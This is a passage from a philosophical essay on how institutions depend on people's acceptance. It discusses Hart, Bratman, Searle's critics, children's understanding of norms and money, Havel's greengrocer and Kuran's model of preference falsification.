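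One of Hart's examples starts with a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because the council made it under powers it got from an order by the Minister of Health. The order is valid because a statute allowed the minister to make it, and the statute is valid because of the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain ends with that rule. Hart thought it made no more sense to ask whether the rule is valid than to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is the right length. The rule exists only because courts, officials and others actually use it to identify the law.

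Searle's layers of statuses also end in something that people simply accept. But Hart was more specific about who has to accept it. He distinguished people who treat a rule as a standard for everyone, and criticise themselves and others for breaking it, from people who obey "for his part only", out of fear or inertia, and have no view about what others ought to do. People of the first kind take what he called the internal point of view. According to Hart, a legal system exists if two conditions hold:

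- Officials take the internal point of view towards the rule of recognition and the other rules for making and applying law.
- The population generally obeys the laws that these rules identify, from any motive whatever.

Neither condition is enough alone. A Russian émigré who went on claiming an estate under the Tsar's inheritance law still accepted the old test for what counted as law, but hardly anyone in Russia obeyed that law any more.

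For courts to function, judges must both obey the law and object when their colleagues ignore it. If some judges followed Acts of Parliament but did not mind when others ignored those Acts, a tenant might win in one court and lose the same case in another. Eventually people would face contradictory orders, and a marshal would not know which to carry out.

Hart thought that many citizens of a modern state, perhaps most, have no general idea of how to tell whether a law is valid. In a healthy society they will often accept the law as a common standard anyway. But Hart could also imagine a society in which only the officials accepted it. He said such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike", and the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but he saw little reason to deny that it had a legal system. The villagers with their line of stones, by contrast, have no officials, so if hardly any of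 them thought it wrong to cross the line, there would be no rule against crossing it.

Hart's theory also casts doubt on Rousseau's idea that a people confirms its old laws by leaving them in place. Hart argued that the customs English courts apply are law because the courts' rule of recognition gives custom its own place, below statute. He rejected the view of some writers that Parliament tacitly enacts these customs by not abolishing them. If Parliament does not enact a custom by leaving it alone, it is even harder to believe that millions of people who have never heard of the custom do so.

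Officials need not approve of the system either. Hart allows that people may accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest or because they want to do as others do. To win promotion, a judge who finds the monarchy absurd might still apply every Act that the Queen has signed and rebuke a colleague who did not. He seems to meet Hart's condition just as well as a royalist does.

### Bratman's kernel and penumbra

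The American philosopher Michael Bratman combined Hart's idea with his own theory of how people act together. In that theory, when two people paint a house together, each intends that *they* paint it, so the one painting the walls also intends that the other paint the ceilings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to believe that the members of an army or a corporation have such intentions, since most of them have never met. In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman therefore dropped the requirement that everyone who follows an institution's rules has such an intention.

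For example, a university might require its lecturers to hand in their marks by 1 June. The registrar and the heads of department, who intend that everyone do so, are what Bratman calls the rule's kernel. One lecturer does not care when the marks come in, but she meets the deadline to avoid a reprimand. Another just finds it convenient to follow a date that everybody knows. Both belong to the penumbra, the people who comply for other reasons that the kernel's behaviour gives them.

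Roth (2023), in a review of *Shared and Institutional Agency*, explains that the two groups are open to different criticism. A head of department who hands in his own marks late is acting against a policy he has adopted, so his colleagues can accuse him of inconsistency even if the policy is bad, and Bratman allows that a whole institution may be morally bankrupt. They can't accuse the lecturer of this, because she never adopted the policy. They can only point out what will happen to her or appeal to some other interest of hers.

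But Roth asks why, if strategic reasons are enough to explain the lecturer's behaviour, we should not explain everybody's that way and drop the shared intention. One answer is that somebody has to send the reprimand. The registrar may send it because she fears the vice-chancellor, who may insist on it because he fears the governors, but it seems that somebody must eventually want the marks by June. However, the fear could also be circular, with every official enforcing the rule because the others would punish him if he did not. Bratman's theory does not rule this out, since it describes one way an institution can work and does not show that all institutions work that way. A circular institution would have no kernel, and nobody in it would need to want the rule they were all enforcing.

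Roth also asks what happens when the members change. The people who founded the university shared a policy with one another, but they cannot share it in the same way with lecturers born after their deaths. Unless the lecturers have a similar policy of their own, Roth suggests, they are coping with their predecessors' institution rather than participating in it. He thinks this may be realistic rather than a fault in the theory. The same would apply to anyone who grows up under an old constitution.

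People inside an organisation may not know what it is trying to do. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, cites such "alienated" participants as a reason why an institution's intention cannot be the same as an intention its members share. Bratman imagines a company that sends medical supplies abroad, where some staff want to relieve suffering and others want to keep a promise to donors. Brown objects that Bratman cannot properly explain the company's own reason for sending them, which we would need to know to praise the company. The example shows that we should be cautious about inferring even the staff's motives from what an organisation does, let alone the public's.

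### Guns, soldiers and the relevant community

In a dictatorship, the penumbra may include nearly everyone. Even such a regime depends on some acceptance as well as on guns, because Searle's point about the chain of command applies here too. He remarked in 1995 that the man with the gun is often among the least powerful people in the organisation and the most exposed to danger, while the real power belongs to someone at a desk who speaks and writes.

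Han largely agrees with this account of how the person at the desk controls the soldiers, but it does not follow that the soldiers control everyone else by the same kind of acceptance. Han contrasts the 1992 Los Angeles riots, when the police lost control, with the crushing of protests in Prague in 1968 and in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Searle's theory may help to explain what happened in Los Angeles, but in Prague and Tiananmen Square the armed forces prevailed over people who plainly did not accept what was happening.

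The town under curfew shows how Searle and Han could both be right. Suppose there are 100 soldiers and 5,000 residents, and the soldiers can arrest at most 50 people in a night. If ten residents go out after nine, all ten are arrested. If all 5,000 go out, each has only a 1 in 100 chance of arrest, a risk most might gladly take. But nobody wants to be among the first fifty, and the residents have no safe way to arrange to go out together. The soldiers do not have this problem, because they recognise an officer who can tell them all where to stand. So the curfew depends on acceptance, as Searle thought, but requires it from only about 2 percent of the people in the town.

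For Han, the relevant community includes the ruled as well as their rulers, so the acceptance of so few would not be enough. Han allows that party members' acceptance can explain the constitution of the Chinese Communist Party. But the constitution of the People's Republic of China applies to the whole society, and most people in it do not belong to the party. Han also quotes the philosopher Susan Babbitt's complaint that Searle does not say why some people's agreement makes an institution while other people's does not.

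Hart's two conditions provide an answer. A state's constitution applies to everyone, but the people who have to accept it as a standard are those who run the state. Donohue (2020), in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity*, points in a similar direction by explaining social obligations through shared prescriptions and a collective readiness to watch for breaches and punish them. If that is right, an investigator who wants to know whose attitudes support a rule could start with the people who would do something about a breach. Searle could adopt this answer, but it changes the meaning of his formula:

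*We accept (the soldiers have power (the soldiers arrest people who go out after nine))*

The "we" would now include the soldiers and leave out most of the people they arrest.

Han objects that dictators create or maintain many institutional facts, "from money to loyalty", without genuine acceptance by society. That may be true of loyalty, but it is doubtful for money. A woman who detested the East German government could still take its marks in payment and believe that everyone else would too. That is enough for the weak recognition that Searle required in 2010. So she could help sustain the currency by accepting it, even if she only submitted to the constitution.

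Han thinks Searle could escape the objection only by counting forced acceptance as genuine or by giving up the claim that all institutional facts rest on acceptance. With his later, broader notion of acceptance, Searle in effect moved towards the first option. Leezenberg (2011), in *The Contract of Language*, quotes him as saying that many Germans did not endorse the Nazi system but went along with it out of nationalism, indifference, prudence or apathy. Leezenberg objects that this gives legitimate power, which rests on consent, the same logical structure as the power of a regime that people feel unable to resist. He makes the same complaint about Searle's treatment of "You're fired!", which turns a dismissal into something "we" accept even if the employee does not consent.

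Searle can fairly reply that he was explaining what institutions are, not when they are legitimate. But this defence does not help anyone who wants to use his theory to find out what people want, because they need to distinguish consenting from giving in.

Leezenberg also cites one of Searle's own examples, the American Declaration of Independence. In 1776 no rule allowed a group of the King's subjects to make their colonies independent by declaring them so, but they acted as if one did. Leezenberg suggests that if even the United States began this way, struggles for power deserve a more central place in the theory. Britain did not recognise American independence until 1783, after years of war.

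### Burman on consensus and power

Searle's best-known example of everyday social life is a man in a Paris café who orders a beer, drinks it, leaves some money and goes. Burman (2023), in *Nonideal Social Ontology*, compares it with the philosopher Ásta's example of a coder in San Francisco who is one of the guys at the office. After work, the coder goes with colleagues to a bar where people expect everyone to be a conventional man or woman, and there the coder becomes an "other". At a second bar, the coder counts as a butch, a masculine lesbian, and people expect her to buy drinks for the more feminine women.

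Burman argues that Searle, Gilbert and Tuomela describe a harmonious world in which small groups go for walks and picnics and mostly agree about who holds which position. She notes that the cover of the first edition of Searle's 1995 book shows people holding hands and dancing. Following the political philosopher Charles Mills, she calls their approach "ideal" because it leaves out oppression and domination. She does not deny that they may be right about walking together, but she objects that they offer a general theory of society which hides much of what matters in it.

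This is a little hard on Searle, who wrote about totalitarian states and thought the distribution of property was often massively unjust. But he used the same notion of acceptance for these cases as for the café, and we learn little from it about who is dominating whom.

Burman also argues that institutions can exist without collective intentionality. For instance, two royal families might arrange a strategic marriage in which the couple have no irreducible "we intend". Faller (2024), in *A new paradigm in social ontology*, replies that the institution of marriage might still depend on collective intentionality even if this particular marriage does not. Burman's argument counts mainly against Searle's earlier theory, since he had dropped this requirement by 2010.

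Burman's own proposal, the power view, adds other kinds of power to the deontic powers that Searle described. The nurse with $3,000 in her account has a contract that entitles the hospital to give her certain shifts, which is a deontic power. Her manager can also get her to stay late without pay because she is afraid of losing her job. Burman calls this spillover power, since it goes beyond the rights from which it arises. If patients take a male colleague less seriously because he does not fit their ideal of a nurse, he lacks telic power, which depends on how close other people think someone comes to an ideal. If people from poor families have less chance of becoming doctors, that is a matter of structural power, which can exist without anyone knowing about it.

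Thomasson, in a review of *Nonideal Social Ontology*, objects that the book uses "power" in two senses. A deontic power is an entitlement, while the manager's power over the nurse is only an ability. *Critique of telic power* finds a tension between Burman's claim that telic power can exist without deontic power and her examples, in which the two seem to have the same basis. Faller doubts that all social science is ultimately about power, since much of linguistics does not seem to be. Burman also thinks the older theories cannot explain class, but Faller replies that class may depend on who owns factories and land, and people do recognise ownership.

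Thomasson's distinction seems right, and it helps show what Burman has added. The manager could not make the nurse stay late if he had no right to dismiss her, so his extra power still depends on a status. But when the nurse and her colleagues accept the hospital's right to employ and dismiss people, they do not necessarily accept everything managers can do with that right, so even a universally accepted institution can have effects that hardly anyone has agreed to.

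### Ásta on who confers a status

Ásta explains the coder's evening by asking who gives people their statuses. In *Categories We Live By* (2018), she compares giving someone a status to an umpire calling a strike in baseball. The umpire is trying to judge where the ball went, but if he wrongly calls a strike, the pitch is still a strike because his call makes it one. On a simple reading of "X counts as Y in C", by contrast, the path of the ball would settle the matter whatever the umpire said.

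In formal institutions, people with authority confer statuses, as the umpire does. Elsewhere, people with standing in a particular setting confer them, often without realising. The regulars at the second bar see the coder's clothes and manner, take her for a butch and treat her accordingly. Their treatment gives her that status, including what she may do there and what they expect of her. She cannot veto it, and most people in San Francisco have no part in it. Her status changes twice in one evening without anyone in the city changing their mind.

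Ásta's account raises the question of where standing comes from. An umpire has authority because a league appointed him and the players accept its rules, so Searle could say that his calls depend on a larger group's acceptance. It is harder to identify a larger group whose acceptance gives the regulars at a bar their standing. They may have it only because they outnumber a newcomer or can make him feel unwelcome. Ásta's account therefore adds most to Searle's where there is no formal office.

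Burman thinks that Ásta, too, relies so heavily on attitudes that she cannot explain economic class, which may exist even if nobody treats anyone as a member of a class. In *Nonideal Social Ontology and Explanation of Statistical Facts*, Ásta (2025) largely agrees with Burman's book but questions its distinction between nonideal theories and "emancipatory" ones, which aim above all at a just society.

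### When a minority does the accepting

If only a country's officials accept its constitution, the attitude that sustains the constitution is theirs and not the population's. The officials may even have a common purpose. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* (Lovett 2019) argues that setting up a legal system is essentially a matter of constituting a group agent, and that critics of Hart have missed this. Such an agent could have a corporate attitude in List's sense. But if the officials hold the agent together, its attitudes would not automatically belong to the people who merely obey.

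The officials still need these people to obey, because a law that everyone ignores will not last. The obedience of millions therefore helps explain why the constitution survives. But people can obey with almost any attitude towards the constitution, including hatred, or with no attitude at all.

This is a problem even in countries where most citizens accept the constitution. If Hart is right, the legal system could exist without their acceptance, so its existence does not show that they accept it. The courts might open at the same hour, apply the same statutes and collect the same fines whether citizens accept the constitution or only obey it.

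## Whether people must understand or think about what they accept

Many people who accept their country's constitution have never read it, and they know even less about the smaller rules they live under. Searle, describing how he orders a beer in a Paris café, says he knows nothing about the thousand regulations the owner has to obey. For example, the café has to post its prices, and Searle owes only the posted price whether or not he looks at the list.

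If institutions exist because people accept them, rules that customers have never heard of pose a problem, because customers can hardly accept such rules in the way they accept an invitation. Either accepting an institution takes far less thought than accepting an invitation, or something other than acceptance keeps the unknown rules in force.

### Habits that fit the rules

Searle found it puzzling that the rules of an institution explain what people do although most people are not conscious of them. He rejects the idea that people follow these rules unconsciously, in the way many linguists think speakers follow rules of grammar they could never state. He holds that an unconscious mental state must be one that could become conscious, so he thinks it makes no sense to say that people follow a rule they could not become conscious of even in principle.

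Searle's alternative is the Background of capacities and habits. A man who has worked behind a shop counter for twenty years gives change, holds doubtful notes up to the light and turns away foreign coins, but he would struggle to write down the rules he conforms to. On Searle's account, he acts from dispositions that fit the rules, without consulting the rules even unconsciously. He acquired these dispositions because the rules were already in force around him. Customers complained when he gave them too little change, and his employer told him off for taking a foreign coin. The rules therefore explain his behaviour by explaining how he came to have the habits he acts from.

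The Background also helps explain why institutions seem so natural. Searle says children learn to see dollar bills and bathtubs as readily as they do stones and trees, and that it takes effort to see a dollar bill as mere fibre with stains on it.

But a Background may not be an attitude. Schmitz (2013) explains in *Social Rules and the Social Background* that Searle accounts for how social rules work by appealing to unconscious dispositions that do not represent anything. Accepting something, however, normally means having an attitude towards it, and an attitude is about something. If the shopkeeper's acceptance of money consisted only of dispositions, he would be rather like the sheep that keep turning back where a wall used to stand.

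It seems best to separate the shopkeeper's belief from his skill. He believes that the notes in his till are money. He rarely thinks about it but would say so if asked, so this is an ordinary unconscious belief of the kind Searle allows. His skill in handling the notes belongs to the Background. Acceptance is then still an attitude, though one with very little content compared with the rules of a monetary system. Searle himself separates the two less clearly, saying that the Background can ultimately replace some, though not all, of his talk about attitudes. Mäkelä and colleagues read him as placing collective acceptance itself in the Background. On their reading, a theorist attributes acceptance to people because their behaviour would make no sense without it, and the people themselves need not have any corresponding thought.

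It is also unclear how a whole population can share a Background. If it is just a mechanism in each person's brain, it may explain why people behave alike, but not why someone who behaved differently would be making a mistake. If it already contains thoughts that people share, it cannot explain how they came to share them. Some philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein avoid this dilemma by locating the Background in social practices, in which people respond to one another's mistakes. The complaints and reprimands would then be part of what the shopkeeper shares with his customers, as well as the cause of his habits. This would be a large change for Searle, who holds that all attitudes belong to individual minds, but it better explains why there is a right way to do things at the counter.

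### What children accept before they understand it

If people learn institutions largely by correcting one another, children may treat a rule as binding well before they can explain it. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested this with a puppet called Max and games they had invented. In one, "daxing", a player used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. An adult showed the child how to do this, and also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter by itself, presenting this as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, Max announced that he was going to dax and tipped the board.

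In the control version, the adult presented both actions as equally good and did not name a game. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tipped the board exactly the same way.

Each of 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds saw both versions, with different games. The three-year-olds made remarks such as "It does not go like this!" significantly more often when Max was making a mistake. The two-year-olds did not reliably make such remarks. But when the researchers also counted plain commands, such as "Take the stick!", the children protested more at the mistakes, and the two age groups did not differ significantly.

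A second experiment, with 24 three-year-olds who all learned the game, ruled out the possibility that the children simply disliked seeing the blocks used differently. Max said either that he was going to dax or that he would rather build, and then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children objected far more often when he had said he was going to dax. They seem to have understood that the rules apply only to someone playing the game. Another 24 two-year-olds, given simpler games, showed a similar pattern, though they objected only by giving commands.

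Several researchers doubt that these protests show much. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines what the method can and cannot reveal about early understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects more specifically that the rules defining a game are not social norms, so the experiments offer only limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. Rakoczy and colleagues themselves say that games may be special, because a child can grasp one without knowing much about the rest of society, whereas property involves many legal and economic ideas. This is a good reason not to assume that three-year-olds understand property. But the children went beyond expecting Max to use the bat and told him he was doing it wrong, which the sheep never do to one another.

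Children learn much later what a status depends on. In 2018, Alexander Noyes, Frank Keil and Yarrow Dunham told children about communities that had stopped using certain objects. Yale Daily News reported that young children thought a dollar bill would still be useful if everyone in the United States stopped using it, just as a hammer would. According to Noyes, children do not robustly understand that money depends on social practices until they are eight or nine.

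Noyes, Keil and Dunham later asked about people instead of objects in *Institutional Actors* (2020). They told 120 children aged 4 to 11 about an island where, for instance, people called Cauters decided how to punish rule-breakers. One day, all the islanders agreed that a different set of people were now the Cauters. The researchers asked whether a former Cauter could still make up a punishment, and the youngest children mostly thought so. But "can" might mean either "is able to" or "is allowed to", so in a second study they asked 90 children whether the action would still have its effect. For example, they asked whether a speech at a best-friend ceremony would still make two islanders count as best friends if the speaker no longer had that job, and whether people would still laugh at a funny joke told by someone who was no longer a joke-teller.

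The table gives the average share of cases in which children said that the action would no longer have its effect:

| Age | Actions that need a status, such as the ceremony | Ordinary actions, such as the joke |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 32% | 28% |
| 6–7 | 41% | 16% |
| 8–9 | 77% | 8% |

The youngest children treated the ceremony much like the joke. Noyes and colleagues acknowledge that the task required a lot of attention and memory, so younger children may understand more than they showed. Empirical work on how people think about things such as money and borders is also sparse, according to Dunham (2026) in *The emergence of "institutional" cognition*.

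Still, the two sets of results suggest that for several years a child can insist on a rule without knowing that it depends on people. A five-year-old may tell her brother that he has to pay for his sweets and also believe that coins would work as money no matter what anyone thought of them. She recognises a status and a duty, which is what Searle requires. But she does not meet Hume's condition for implied consent, because she does not think the matter depends on anyone's choice.

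### Chimpanzees that hunt together

If children can take part in institutions with so little understanding, animals might be able to as well. Searle reserves statuses for human beings, but he thinks that many animals have collective intentionality. Kaufmann (2026) argues in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities* that Searle's account of such intentionality is too demanding to cover animals without language.

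Kaufmann's main example is group hunting among the chimpanzees of the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast. Before a hunt, a chimpanzee might anticipate that it will drive the prey towards another member of the group. Following Bratman, Kaufmann suggests that each animal has its own intention, attributes intentions to the others, and has plans that mesh with theirs, so the explanation doesn't require an irreducible "we intend". A chimpanzee also doesn't need the concepts that a human observer would use to describe its plan. It may be enough that it can tell situations apart, judge which are similar and prepare to act accordingly. Kaufmann calls the resulting group a "hunting team" and counts it as a simple social entity.

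Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello argued in 2007 that such animals merely coordinate and do not share intentions. Kaufmann replies that chimpanzees in a later experiment paid attention to their partners and knew something about their roles, so when they fail to cooperate they may lack interest rather than understanding. The evidence from the forest is harder to interpret, and Kaufmann concedes that it is very controversial whether the hunters really collaborate or each chase the same prey for themselves at the same time.

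If Kaufmann is right, acting together takes less thought than Searle supposed. But that would not show that institutions also take less thought, and Kaufmann deliberately leaves statuses aside. If a chimpanzee abandons its place in the hunt, the prey may escape. For that place to be something like an office, the other chimpanzees would also have to treat the deserter as having done something it must not do, as the three-year-olds treated Max.

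### A lost banknote and an unnoticed recession

People can be ignorant of institutional facts as well as of the rules behind them. Searle imagines a dollar bill that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floor. Nobody ever uses it or thinks of it as money, but it is money all the same. His explanation is the one that covers the nurse's bank balance: people accept the type and do not have to accept each note. One can see the difference by moving a few words:

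*For every note z, we accept (if z meets the conditions, z is money)*

*We accept (for every note z, if z meets the conditions, z is money)*

The first formula requires people to have an attitude towards each note, including the one under the floor, while the second requires only one attitude, towards a general rule that covers the lost note even if nobody thinks of it. The order is easy to get wrong. Epstein (2013) points out in *Social Objects Without Intentions* that when the philosopher Amie Thomasson tried to separate general rules from attitudes to particular things, she wrote the general rule in the first form, although she needed the second.

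This answer does not work for recessions. An economy could shrink for a year, and thousands of people could lose their jobs, in a society where nobody had the concept of a recession. People there would accept neither the particular recession nor the type. Thomasson used recessions and racism as examples of social facts that can exist without anyone having attitudes towards them. She also observes, in a passage quoted in *Institutional Externalism*, that a society is superstitious if it widely believes that rituals have supernatural effects, whether or not anyone accepts a rule about what counts as superstition. Muhammad Ali Khalidi also doubts that all social kinds depend on attitudes towards them. He thinks Searle's model fits best where laws set the conditions for membership, as they do for prime ministers and permanent residents.

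In 2010, Searle replied that recessions are "systematic fallouts" of institutional facts. People recognise wages, loans, prices and contracts, and their many dealings in these things sometimes add up to a recession. A recession has no deontic powers of its own, since nobody gains a right or a duty merely because there is one. A legislature could change this by passing a law that raised unemployment benefit whenever output fell for two quarters in a row. Recessions would then have a status under that law, and Searle's theory would apply to them.

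The reply is reasonable, but it limits what Searle's theory explains. Acceptance creates statuses, but much of what social scientists study is the effects of those statuses, which people may never have noticed. Thomasson mentions Marxist and feminist claims that money and the division of labour have oppressive consequences that nobody intended. A population could accept all its institutions without knowing about such consequences, let alone wanting them.

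It is harder to classify a norm that nobody has noticed. Epstein cites a 2004 study of an American high school in which Peter Bearman and his colleagues found implicit taboos about choosing partners. The researchers needed sophisticated theory to describe these taboos, and the students had no concept of them. If the students happened to avoid certain partners, the pattern could be another fallout. If they would have thought it wrong to choose such a partner, they were enforcing a rule that none of them could have stated, which looks more like a status that people maintain through the Background.

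### Why a cowrie shell can be money at the bottom of the sea

Epstein thinks that discussions of acceptance often treat two questions as one. The first is why a particular bill is a dollar. The answer is that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it, a fact Epstein calls the *ground*. The second is why being issued by the Bureau makes anything a dollar. Searle answers that people in the United States collectively accept a rule to that effect. Epstein calls a fact of this kind an *anchor*, because it puts the rule in place.

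Cowrie shells show why the distinction matters. Many societies have used them as money, and people collected them without minting or marking them. Under the rule, a shell only has to come from the snail *Cypraea moneta* to be money. Epstein imagines a nineteenth-century West African treasure hunter who maps the deposits of money on the seabed. She is right to call the shells money even though nobody has ever touched them or thought about them. People's attitudes help explain why such shells are money, but no individual shell has to have been thought about to count as money.

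The grounds of some other institutional facts include someone's state of mind. Murder requires malice aforethought, whereas a person can commit involuntary manslaughter without intending to kill anyone. So the claim that an institutional fact depends on what people think could be about its ground or its anchor. The banknote under the floor is puzzling only if one expects people's acceptance to be part of the ground.

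Epstein also asks how much thought an anchor requires. The possible anchors he lists range from explicit agreement on a rule, through widespread individual intentions, to mere regularities in what people do. He suspects that different institutions have different anchors, and he doubts that people must always accept the rule itself. Modern money is his best example. Banks create most dollars as they lend, without printing bills, and each bank keeps its records in its own way. Economists do not agree on the main functions of the banking system, so they do not agree on exactly what money does. Tuomela tried to make acceptance less demanding by requiring it only from a group's "operative" members, such as its officials. But if monetary theorists and central bankers cannot agree on the rule either, it is hard to name anybody who accepts it.

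This is a strong argument against the idea that someone must accept a full and correct definition of the dollar, but a weaker one against the idea that people accept something much simpler.

### Whether a whole population can be wrong about its money

It seemed at first that everyone could be wrong about a particular banknote but not about whether dollar bills as a kind are money. Francesco Guala, who with Hindriks explains institutions as rules in equilibrium, thinks that people can all be wrong about the nature of any institution, and he uses this against theories of acceptance. As Mäkelä and colleagues report, he takes such theories to imply roughly the following:

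*Necessarily, if X is money, then X meets condition C, and we accept (X is money if and only if X meets C)*

If the nature of money depended on what people accept about it, a community could not be mistaken about what makes something money, because its own opinion would settle the matter. Economists could find out what money is by asking people in the street. Guala thinks social scientists can make discoveries about money, so he concludes that its nature does not depend on what people accept about it.

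Petri Ylikoski and Pekka Mäkelä describe a community whose members all believe that a coin's value is a natural property of the coin. They still price their goods in coins, accept coins as payment and save them for old age. It would be strange to deny that they have money. They are in much the same position as the five-year-olds, except that they never outgrow the belief.

Adults do not all share one theory of money. Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, told 195 people about a "post-America" in which the government had collapsed and the survivors traded with cigarettes or shells. They then saw a picture of an old dollar bill and rated the statement "This is money" from 1 to 6. About 28 percent gave it the lowest score and 37 percent the highest, although most of them understood that dollar bills no longer counted as money in that society. Across this study and a similar one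 about an imaginary island, roughly 40 percent of people went only by what the society now used as money, 25 percent only by whether someone had made the object to be money, and 30 percent by both. In the second study, education in economics made no detectable difference.

In another experiment, the researchers separated being used as money from being recognised as money. They described eight objects to 198 people, covering every combination of three features: whether somebody had made the object as a means of payment, whether people used it in trade, and whether local norms and the government recognised it as payment. Recognition raised the ratings most, by about 2 points on the six-point scale, against 1.2 for use and 1.1 for original purpose. Searle might welcome this result, but the participants fell into two groups. For 42 percent, use in trade was enough to make something money even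 if nobody recognised it as such, while the other 58 percent disagreed.

These people disagree about what money is, but they would presumably all pay with the same notes at a supermarket. This suggests that people can use a currency without sharing a theory of money, so a theory of acceptance should not require them to share one.

Searle does not require people to understand or think about what they accept. Guala himself quotes him as saying that people need not be aware of the form of collective intentionality by which they give objects a function, and that they may do so because of a false theory. People might accept banknotes, for instance, only because they wrongly believe that the central bank holds gold for every one of them. Mäkelä and colleagues add that Guala's argument conflates the concept a community needs, of what passes as money locally, with the one economists seek, of what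 all currencies have in common. People who believe that coins are naturally valuable can be right about which coins will buy bread in their town but wrong about what makes anything money. Mäkelä and colleagues say that, to take part, such people may need to understand little more than that one can buy things with money.

This seems a good defence of Searle, though it leaves him with a weak claim. The believers in natural value think they have noticed a status the coins already had. An observer can still say that they accept the coins as money, because they treat whoever holds a coin as entitled to pay with it. As long as the practice goes on, they cannot all be wrong in believing, roughly, that people here take these things in payment. But Guala would hardly object to that, since he thinks money consists of such actions and expectations.

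### Accepting whatever the mint issues

A gap remains between people's sparse beliefs and the detailed rules they live under. *Institutional Externalism* suggests asking people what powers a company's chief executive has, or what they agreed to when they last updated their music software. Few could say, even though the powers and obligations are quite specific, and for many contracts no expert has the details in mind on everyone's behalf.

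The paper's solution is that people in institutional settings share only a general intention to treat as valid whatever laws, contracts and certificates the established procedures produce, and defer to those documents for the details. A couple can marry without knowing marriage law because they and everybody else let the law and the certificate determine what the couple has taken on.

Deference also allows for mistakes that everybody shares. Suppose team A beats team B 3–1, but the spectators are all on a drug and remember the score the wrong way round, and national television broadcasts the wrong result. Everyone now believes, wrongly, that B won. If they found out what had happened, they would correct the result rather than say it had changed, because they accept that the team with more goals wins, and A scored more goals.

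One of the paper's examples needs a qualification. Two people agree to write down a promise of five euros, but the computer prints 500. Between friends, the mistake would change nothing. In an institutional procedure, according to the paper, they would have to take a further step to change the facts. That is often true, but the mistyped entry in the nurse's bank account did not make her $27,000 richer, even before anyone corrected it. People defer to a whole system rather than to each document by itself, and the system usually includes rules about errors.

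*Institutional Externalism* presents deference as a radical alternative to Searle's theory because the contents of documents, rather than those of shared attitudes, determine people's rights. In Epstein's terms, though, the documents can serve as grounds while the general willingness to defer serves as an anchor. Searle could then keep his claim that institutions depend on acceptance, provided that what people accept can be as minimal as "whatever the mint issues counts".

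Many people may understand even less about what they accept. A shopkeeper can accept coins without knowing that a mint exists, by assuming that whatever everyone else takes is money. The Somalis who kept taking shillings after their central bank collapsed hardly needed to know who had printed the notes.

Such thin acceptance explains how millions of people can sustain institutions that none of them could describe. It also means that officials can change what people accept without changing anybody's mind. If the mint issues a smaller coin next year, a person who accepts whatever it issues has in effect accepted the new coin before seeing it or forming an opinion about it. Rousseau's objection to promising to want whatever a ruler wants tomorrow does not apply here, because a person can be ready to take tomorrow's coins without wanting them.

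## What compliance shows about what people want

A shopkeeper who takes the mint's new coin goes along with a decision he may never have thought about. Still, people often treat compliance as a sign of support, as when a government points out that hardly anyone protests against it. Compliance is evidence of support only to the extent that people who do not support the government would behave differently from those who do, because otherwise an observer could not tell the two groups apart.

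### The greengrocer's sign

In *The Power of the Powerless*, Václav Havel (1978), a Czech playwright who later became president, describes this kind of compliance under communist rule. A greengrocer puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window among the onions and carrots. He does not care what it says. He displays it because headquarters sent it with the vegetables, everyone displays one, and he could get into trouble if he refused. Havel thinks the greengrocer is really telling the world that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace.

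The greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying that he was afraid and therefore obedient, even though the sign would be true. The official slogan spares him this embarrassment, because he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting. Havel says people like him need not accept the lie, as long as they accept their life within it. The greengrocer accepts the regime in Searle's broad sense.

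Some invented numbers show how little his sign reveals. Suppose that half the shopkeepers in a town support the regime, and that 99 percent of them display the sign, as do 98 percent of the others. The probability that a shopkeeper with a sign supports the regime is then:

*0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.503*

Seeing the sign raises the probability that the shopkeeper is a supporter from 50 percent to just over 50. A window without the sign would be more informative. Only 1 percent of supporters don't display it, compared with 2 percent of the others, so a shopkeeper without a sign has a two in three chance of not being a supporter. The sign might also be good evidence if refusing to display it were safe. If 60 percent of supporters but only 10 percent of the others displayed it, six out of seven shopkeepers with a sign would be supporters.

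Havel invented the greengrocer, and he assumes that most shopkeepers never think about their slogans. He knew the system from the inside, but his essay cannot show how many real shopkeepers believed in it. He is more convincing about the effect of the signs. Each greengrocer who displays one helps create the impression that everybody conforms, which gives the next one a reason to conform too.

### Ten people and a protest

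The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses "private preference" to mean the position someone would take in a secret ballot. In his theory, people decide which side to take in public based on how others will reward or punish them and how much they dislike compromising their integrity. The rewards and punishments depend on how many people are on each side. People ignore the benefits of a better government because one person's choice has almost no effect on whether they get one.

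A simplified version needs only ten people. Let *g* be how much better a person would feel about protesting than about pretending to support the government. If she actually prefers the government, *g* is negative. Let *n* be the number of others who are protesting. Protesting gets safer as *n* rises, and eventually it becomes awkward to stay at home. Suppose that a person protests if

*g + n ≥ 6*

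Her threshold, the number of others she needs to see before she joins them, is therefore 6 − *g*.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Nobody protests, because even A and B are each waiting for one other person to protest. The government seems to have ten loyal citizens, but in a secret ballot six would vote against it, three would vote for it and G would not mind either way.

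Then a policeman insults A. Her *g* rises from 5 to 6, so her threshold falls to 0 and she protests alone. B now sees one protester and joins her. C sees two and joins them, D sees three, and so on until J, who needed nine, joins. All ten are now protesting, including three who prefer the government. A secret ballot would still go six to three against the government. The revolt therefore understates the government's popularity, which the earlier silence had overstated.

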